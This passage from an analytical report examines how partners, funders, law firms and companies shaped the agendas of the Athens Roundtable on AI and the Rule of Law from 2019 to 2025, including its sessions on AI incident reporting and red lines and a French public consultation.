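The OECD's AI Principles were on the programme in 2019. The OECD co-hosted the Roundtable in 2022 and 2023, provided the venue in Paris in 2024 and was a partner in 2025. *More partnerships, more insights, better tools* (2025), its AI team's review of 2024, says the OECD hosted that year's event and TFS organised it. According to Infocom, the theme in Paris was international coordination on accountability. That theme suited the OECD, but it would have suited almost any of the partners, so the evidence for the OECD's influence that year is weak.

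The case is much stronger for 2025, when the subject was AI incidents, or events in which an AI system causes harm. The OECD had been working on these for some time. It runs a monitor that tracks press reports of them, and in 2024 it published definitions of the main terms. That December it held a session on incidents at its conference on AI and work. The OECD's *AI Incidents* (2024), the event page, called standardised reporting a key priority. A proposal for a common reporting framework followed in February 2025.

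On 14 November 2025, TFS and the OECD's network of AI specialists held a workshop in Paris for experts on AI incidents. Three weeks later, 36 people from 12 countries continued the discussion in a closed session at the London Roundtable. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's report of that session, states that it built on the workshop and the OECD's work. The participants included staff from the OECD, UNESCO, government AI safety institutes and leading AI companies. Their task was to identify gaps in existing incident reporting systems and obstacles to better ones, and to recommend remedies.

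They disagreed on what counts as an incident. Some wanted to count only proven harm, while others wanted to include near misses. They also differed over deliberate misuse of a system that is working as designed, and over diffuse effects such as mass job losses, which have no single cause. The report compares the OECD's definition with three others. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose and a pharmacist notices in time. Under the OECD's terms, that would be a "hazard", because it could plausibly have led to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, would count it as an incident, since it includes near misses. It would probably not be a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, which requires actual harm.

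Another difficulty was that AI safety institutes understand the most advanced models but cannot enforce anything, partly because companies give them access voluntarily, while regulators have legal powers but often lack the technical staff to use them. The Future Society recommended formal channels between the institutes and regulators, regular emergency drills, and automatic "circuit breakers" that would stop a system once risk passed a set level. It also wanted governments to require reports of severe incidents but keep reporting of near misses voluntary.

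The recommendations include the OECD's framework as an example of those that international institutions should help countries apply. But TFS also recommended a classification scheme from the AI Incident Database and cited its own earlier work on preventing serious incidents. TFS transcribed and analysed the discussion, which took place under the Chatham House rule. That rule forbids participants to reveal who said what, so it is impossible to tell whether OECD staff or someone else argued for the framework. Even so, this session provides the strongest evidence of a partner's influence in any edition since 2022, because the workshop and the framework both preceded it and the report acknowledges the connection.

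A parallel closed session covered AI red lines, which are proposed international prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that people judge unacceptable. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) traces the session to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that TFS helped launch in September 2025, around the United Nations General Assembly. The session drew 76 experts from 16 countries, more than twice as many people as the session on incidents.

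They discussed seven areas, ranging from the manipulation of children to loss of control over advanced systems. One proposal was to ban AI systems from updating themselves without human involvement. Participants pointed out that companies were already using AI to improve AI, so any limit would look arbitrary, and that a universal rule would need the United States and China to cooperate. OECD and UNESCO staff were also present, but nothing connects the session to either body's own work, so the two bodies' influence on it gets the weakest grade. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which attended both sessions, wrote that this one was meant to "socialise and refine" the idea of red lines.

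### Publicity and comparison

There is some basis for the criticism that these four bodies used the Roundtable to advertise their own instruments. The 2019 programme gave CEPEJ and IEEE four times as long to present their principles as to compare them. The 2022 panel on international agreements consisted of three officials, each from the organisation behind one of the texts under discussion. Officials in that position have little reason to dwell on failures, and the panel included no judge or regulator who had tried to apply the texts.

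The purpose of the meeting was to compare instruments, and participants had to hear what was in them first. COHUBICOL's *Diver to attend roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2019), a notice from a research project on law and computing, supports this with an attendee's account. It described a discussion of several recent attempts to write principles, which included the possibility that courts should not adopt AI at all. According to Kritikos, the international organisations' representatives agreed in 2020 that the EU, the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe should work together more closely. TFS's report on the 2025 incident session, published in 2026, printed the OECD's definition of an incident alongside competing definitions.

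The reply is convincing about the purpose, but it weakens the case that the partners had influence. If TFS wanted to compare the leading instruments, it had to invite the bodies that wrote them, and it would have put their texts on the agenda whether or not they asked. This doubt applies less to the 2025 incident session, because the OECD helped with the preparatory work.

The Roundtable also received publicity through its partners. TFS advertised the 2025 edition on the OECD's AI policy site, in *Facing the stakes of AI together*, under a disclaimer that the views were not necessarily the OECD's. IEEE-USA's *The Athens Roundtable* (2023) invited American engineers to the Washington meeting. The Council of Europe had left the list of co-hosts before its Framework Convention on AI was finished. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the Council of Europe (2026) has since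 promoted it at AI for Good, a United Nations event.

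## Hosts in the United States, France and Britain, and the funders and law firms

Most of the Roundtable's other partners had no AI principles or treaty of their own to present. They could offer money, professional expertise or a venue close to policymakers, and some offered more than one. It is fairly easy to find out who provided rooms and speakers, but almost nothing is public about who paid.

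### Judges and lawyers in the online editions

The 2020 and 2021 editions needed no venue, so their American co-hosts were useful mainly for the people they could reach. The National Judicial College trains judges and later hosted UNESCO's AI course for them. The Jain Family Institute came to the subject through research on digital ethics. TFS invited two of its staff to the 2019 meeting, and the institute's *AI and the rule of law* describes the plan they returned with, to extend its work on teaching ethics to judges, practising lawyers and law students. The institute was looking for partners among the other participants, and a year later it co-hosted the Roundtable with the college. Like UNESCO, it seems to have taken up a theme that was already on the agenda.

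New York University's Center on Civil Justice was a co-host in 2021. The invitation, NYU School of Law's *2021 Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2021), advertised breakout sessions on civil liability, regulatory compliance, and privacy and consumer protection. It recommended them to judges, lawyers, company legal departments and compliance officers. There is only weak evidence that the centre chose civil liability as a subject. The subject fits the centre's field, and UNESCO's course, which began three months later, left it out, but the invitation says only that leading practitioners would run the sessions.

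### Washington in 2023

George Washington University (GW) provided an auditorium in Washington, D.C., and two of the co-hosts. These were its Institute for International Science and Technology Policy (IISTP) and TRAILS, a $20 million research institute on trustworthy AI that GW co-leads with other institutions.

Five members of Congress spoke, according to GW Today's *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023): Senators Richard Blumenthal, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, and Representatives Yvette Clarke and Sara Jacobs. All five are Democrats. Five at one edition was unusual, and the Washington location probably helped, though the Roundtable had attracted members of Congress without meeting there. Clarke had spoken at the online meeting in 2020, and Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, was on the 2022 programme with a recorded keynote.

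The senators mostly talked about bills and Congress's past failures. Schatz wanted "future-proof principles" that would guide companies and protect consumers. He had introduced legislation to label AI-generated content and to have a federal commission design a system of regulation. Klobuchar was working with two Republicans and another Democrat on a ban on deceptive AI-generated content in federal elections. Blumenthal argued that Congress had failed to protect privacy or restrain social media companies in the 2010s, and that this had left a few monopolies with power over much of the economy.

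GW's vice provost for research, Pamela Norris, told the meeting that the university was "not only convening these conversations but shaping them". GW Today's coverage gives this some support, reporting that Susan Ariel Aaronson and David Broniatowski of TRAILS, the dean of the Elliott School and another GW institute director took part in panels and conversations. GW falls in the middle grade of evidence because nothing links a session to its own research.

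The evidence is weaker for the World Bank, which appears only in the list of co-hosts. Homo Digitalis and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the two civil society groups on the list, also appear only there that year, although the centre's president had moderated a panel in 2022. Their presence fits The Future Society's description of the Roundtable as "civil society-led" in its announcement, but The Future Society is itself a civil society organisation and could have used the phrase without them.

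### Why the 2023 edition was about generative AI

TFS announced that the Washington meeting would examine the risks of foundation models and generative AI. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and generative AI produces text, images or other content. IISTP's *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2023) attributed this focus to a "seismic shift" since the previous edition, and mentioned worries about safety and security, generative AI in consumer products, and the growing power of large technology companies. Homo Digitalis also used the phrase "seismic shift". Both co-hosts probably adapted a text from TFS, so the shared wording is not evidence that either had asked for the subject.

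The meeting's timing explains its focus on generative AI better than its location does. It opened exactly one year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then China had issued rules for generative AI, the White House had issued an executive order and Britain had held the first AI Safety Summit. Any conference on AI governance would have had trouble avoiding the subject. TFS had also included a panel on general-purpose AI in the 2022 Brussels programme, before ChatGPT had spread. Meeting in Washington probably had more effect on how people discussed generative AI than on whether they did, because American legislators talked about federal elections and what Congress had failed to do about social media.

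### The French partners and their consultation

The 2024 meeting at the OECD's headquarters was an official lead-up event to the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The summit was a partner, as was the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), the French government's advisory council on digital matters. The other French partners were the AI & Society Institute, based at the École normale supérieure; a technology hub at the university Sciences Po; and Make.org, which runs online public consultations. No American or British government body had a comparable title when the Roundtable met in Washington and London.

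In September 2024 TFS, CNNum, Make.org and the two academic bodies opened a public consultation to inform the summit, in partnership with the French presidency. According to the launch announcement, *AI and Democracy*, the public could propose ideas and vote on them online, while academics and civil society organisations could send written contributions on the summit's themes. Both parts were open in English and French. The partners planned to present the results at the Roundtable in December.

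The public part ran from 16 September to 4 November. Make.org's report on it, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), counted 11,661 participants, who submitted 575 proposals and cast 121,325 votes. Make.org accepted 502 of the proposals. Voters could support a proposal, oppose it or remain neutral, and Make.org used the shares to sort the proposals:

- A popular proposal needed more than 60 per cent of votes in favour. Make.org then raised the bar to 63 per cent to remove borderline cases.
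- A controversial proposal had less than 60 per cent in favour and more than 15 per cent against. Here the stricter limits were less than 55 per cent in favour and more than 20 per cent against.
- Make.org set aside proposals that more than 60 per cent of voters opposed, or on which more than 40 per cent were neutral.

A proposal with 50 per cent in favour, 25 per cent against and 25 per cent neutral would therefore count as controversial. One with 62 per cent in favour would pass the first test for popularity but fail the second. Make.org grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

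The popular ideas included keeping AI under human control, labelling AI-generated content, strengthening laws and setting common ethical rules across countries. Stopping the use of AI entirely was controversial. So was using it to simplify administrative procedures, although this idea had the most proposals, at 56.

Voters were also divided over six proposals that favoured using AI to simplify the justice system, for instance through chatbots that explain legal texts or tools that help judges decide on penalties. This was the result closest to the Roundtable's original subject, and the Roundtable had been discussing such uses of AI since 2019.

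People chose whether to take part, so the percentages do not measure general public opinion. Make.org compared the participants' age and sex with figures from INSEE, the French statistics office, which suggests that most of them lived in France.

TFS led the expert part and consulted more than 200 people from universities, unions, nonprofits and scientific organisations on five continents. Its summary of both parts, *Citizens and Experts Unite*, gives five priorities for the summit: governance that includes civil society and poorer countries, common safety standards, education, environmental sustainability, and AI in the public interest. One proposal, which fitted the theme of accountability in Paris, was a "report card" on whether AI companies had kept their commitments.

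The consultation is the strongest evidence of what the French partners contributed, because they helped produce material for the Roundtable to discuss. Their influence is hard to separate from that of TFS, which helped launch the consultation and ran half of it. The summit's organisers later acknowledged several thousand contributions from the consultation and the written submissions, which confirms that they received the material but not that they acted on it.

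### London and the Indian summit

No British public body was a formal co-host in 2025. *Facing the stakes of AI together* names only the OECD and UNESCO as partners, and the venue, the Royal United Services Institute, is an independent think tank. One of the speakers, however, was Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the government.

The Cooperative AI Foundation hosted the speakers' reception at the House of Lords. In the closed sessions the next day, it raised its main concern, that tests of individual AI models can miss dangers that arise when many AI agents interact. Several agents could each take a step that looks harmless and together create a biological threat, or an error could spread from one agent to another like a computer worm. The foundation also noted that one speaker in the public sessions had warned that automated transactions might start a bank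 run. It did not claim to have suggested that subject, so its influence on the agenda is unproven.

The London edition was an official "Pre-Summit Event" of India's 2026 AI Impact Summit. India's high commissioner in London, Vikram Doraiswami, spoke, but India was not a partner. India's involvement seems to have been smaller than that of France, whose summit was a partner and was due to receive the results of the consultation. India appears briefly in TFS's report on AI incidents, which recommends national incident databases and cites the Indian government's announcement of one. An Indian official may have raised the idea in London, or TFS may have read the announcement.

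### What is public about the money

No published source gives the amount any partner paid towards an edition or shows whether co-hosts had to pay. Participants could register for the Washington meeting for free, so ticket sales did not cover its cost.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the organisers' partner in 2022 and a co-host in 2023, is the most prominent funder on the lists. Its president, Vilas Dhar, gave a ten-minute keynote in Brussels straight after the introductory remarks, and TFS announced him as a speaker in 2023 and 2025. The foundation funds work on AI, and its *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* announced $75.8 million for 149 grants in 13 countries, partly to strengthen the institutions that govern AI, which is close to the Roundtable's own purpose. The total does not indicate what the foundation gave to the Roundtable.

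TFS's American tax filings show its finances only in broad terms. ProPublica's *Future Society Inc* lists revenue of $3,406,697 for 2024, with 95.8 per cent from contributions and $40,000 from services, and expenses of $1,927,009. Sponsorship of the Paris meeting could be counted as either contributions or services, so the small figure for services does not rule out large payments from partners.

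Cause IQ, which compiles data on American nonprofits, reports $2,107,052 in contributions to TFS in 2023. It also lists grants of $1 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $300,000 from the Laidir Foundation and $625 from the Issroff Family Foundation. None of the grants' stated purposes mentions the Roundtable.

### Companies and law firms on the 2022 programme

The 2022 edition had the most corporate backing, and readers can use its programme to match the backers with sessions. The table includes the McGovern Foundation for comparison.

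| Backer | Title in 2022 | Session | Staff on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGovern Foundation | Partner | Keynote, 10 minutes | Vilas Dhar |
| Cravath | Co-host | Enforcing the EU's AI Act, 55 minutes | Katherine Forrest, one of six speakers |
| Amazon Web Services | Co-host | General-purpose AI, 55 minutes | Sasha Rubel, one of four speakers |
| Amazon Web Services | Co-host | Opening of the second day, 25 minutes | Michael Punke, one of five speakers |
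| Debevoise & Plimpton | Supporter | AI regulation in the United States, 20 minutes | Avi Gesser, moderator; Anna Gressel, speaker |
| Arnold & Porter | Supporter | Regulatory compliance, 30 minutes | Peter Schildkraut, moderator and speaker |

These sessions took up 195 of the 420 minutes on the programme, not counting the hour for networking, but the backers' staff moderated or were the only speakers for just 60 of those minutes. A higher title did not bring more control over a session, since the two firms that moderated sessions were supporters, while Cravath, a co-host, had one seat on a large panel.

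Arnold & Porter's session best fits the idea that a firm brought its own expertise. The Athens Roundtable asked the panel how compliance could give businesses a competitive advantage, how they should prepare for inconsistent rules in different countries, and what data laws meant for document retention. These are questions that clients ask law firms. But compliance was also on the agenda in 2020 and 2021, so the firm may have influenced the questions more than the choice of subject. Arnold & Porter later supported the 2024 edition in Paris. Paul, Weiss co-hosted in 2023, but only its listing as a co-host connects it with that year's agenda.

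### Should companies co-host talks about their own regulation?

The objection to corporate co-hosts is that they gain influence over a discussion of rules that will bind them, and respectability from appearing beside public institutions. The clearest case is Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services and had a representative on the general-purpose AI panel, whose topics included developers' legal responsibility. The next day, Punke was the only company executive among the five opening speakers.

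More than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations made similar complaints about Britain's 2023 AI summit, Computer Weekly reported, partly because large technology companies dominated it and workers had no place there. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) warned that civil society groups in AI governance lack money, face unclear selection procedures and risk being used for others' ends.

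The usual defence is that companies know things that regulators need to know. TFS's report on incidents explains that developers understand how a model behaves, while the businesses that deploy it see effects that the developers never do. The organisers of AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the British summit, considered a mixture of civil society, academia and industry essential to its success. They had industry partners, so they were hardly neutral, but a debate about regulation without anyone who has to comply would probably miss practical problems.

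This is a better argument for inviting companies to speak than for making them co-hosts. Google and Microsoft executives spoke in 2020, and Anthropic's staff spoke in 2022 and 2025, but none of these companies appears in the published lists of co-hosts. Microsoft is known to have backed only the dinner in 2019. If companies can contribute their knowledge without being co-hosts, the main reason to make them co-hosts is presumably money, and it is hard to judge whether that is worthwhile without knowing the sums.

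The general-purpose AI panel had as many officials as company representatives, while the compliance panel had no serving regulator and nobody speaking for workers or consumers. The compliance panel's members were Schildkraut, the head of Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, and Miriam Vogel, who led the nonprofit EqualAI and chaired a committee advising the US government. The concern about companies discussing their own regulation among themselves applies more to the compliance panel, even though its law firm was only a supporter.

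Amazon Web Services is the only large AI company in the published lists of co-hosts, and it does not appear after 2022. Staff from leading AI companies attended the closed session on incidents in 2025, although none of the companies co-hosted that year. The Future Society, which wrote the report, still recommended enforceable duties for these companies. It also proposed that governments consider strict liability for some serious incidents, which would let victims claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.
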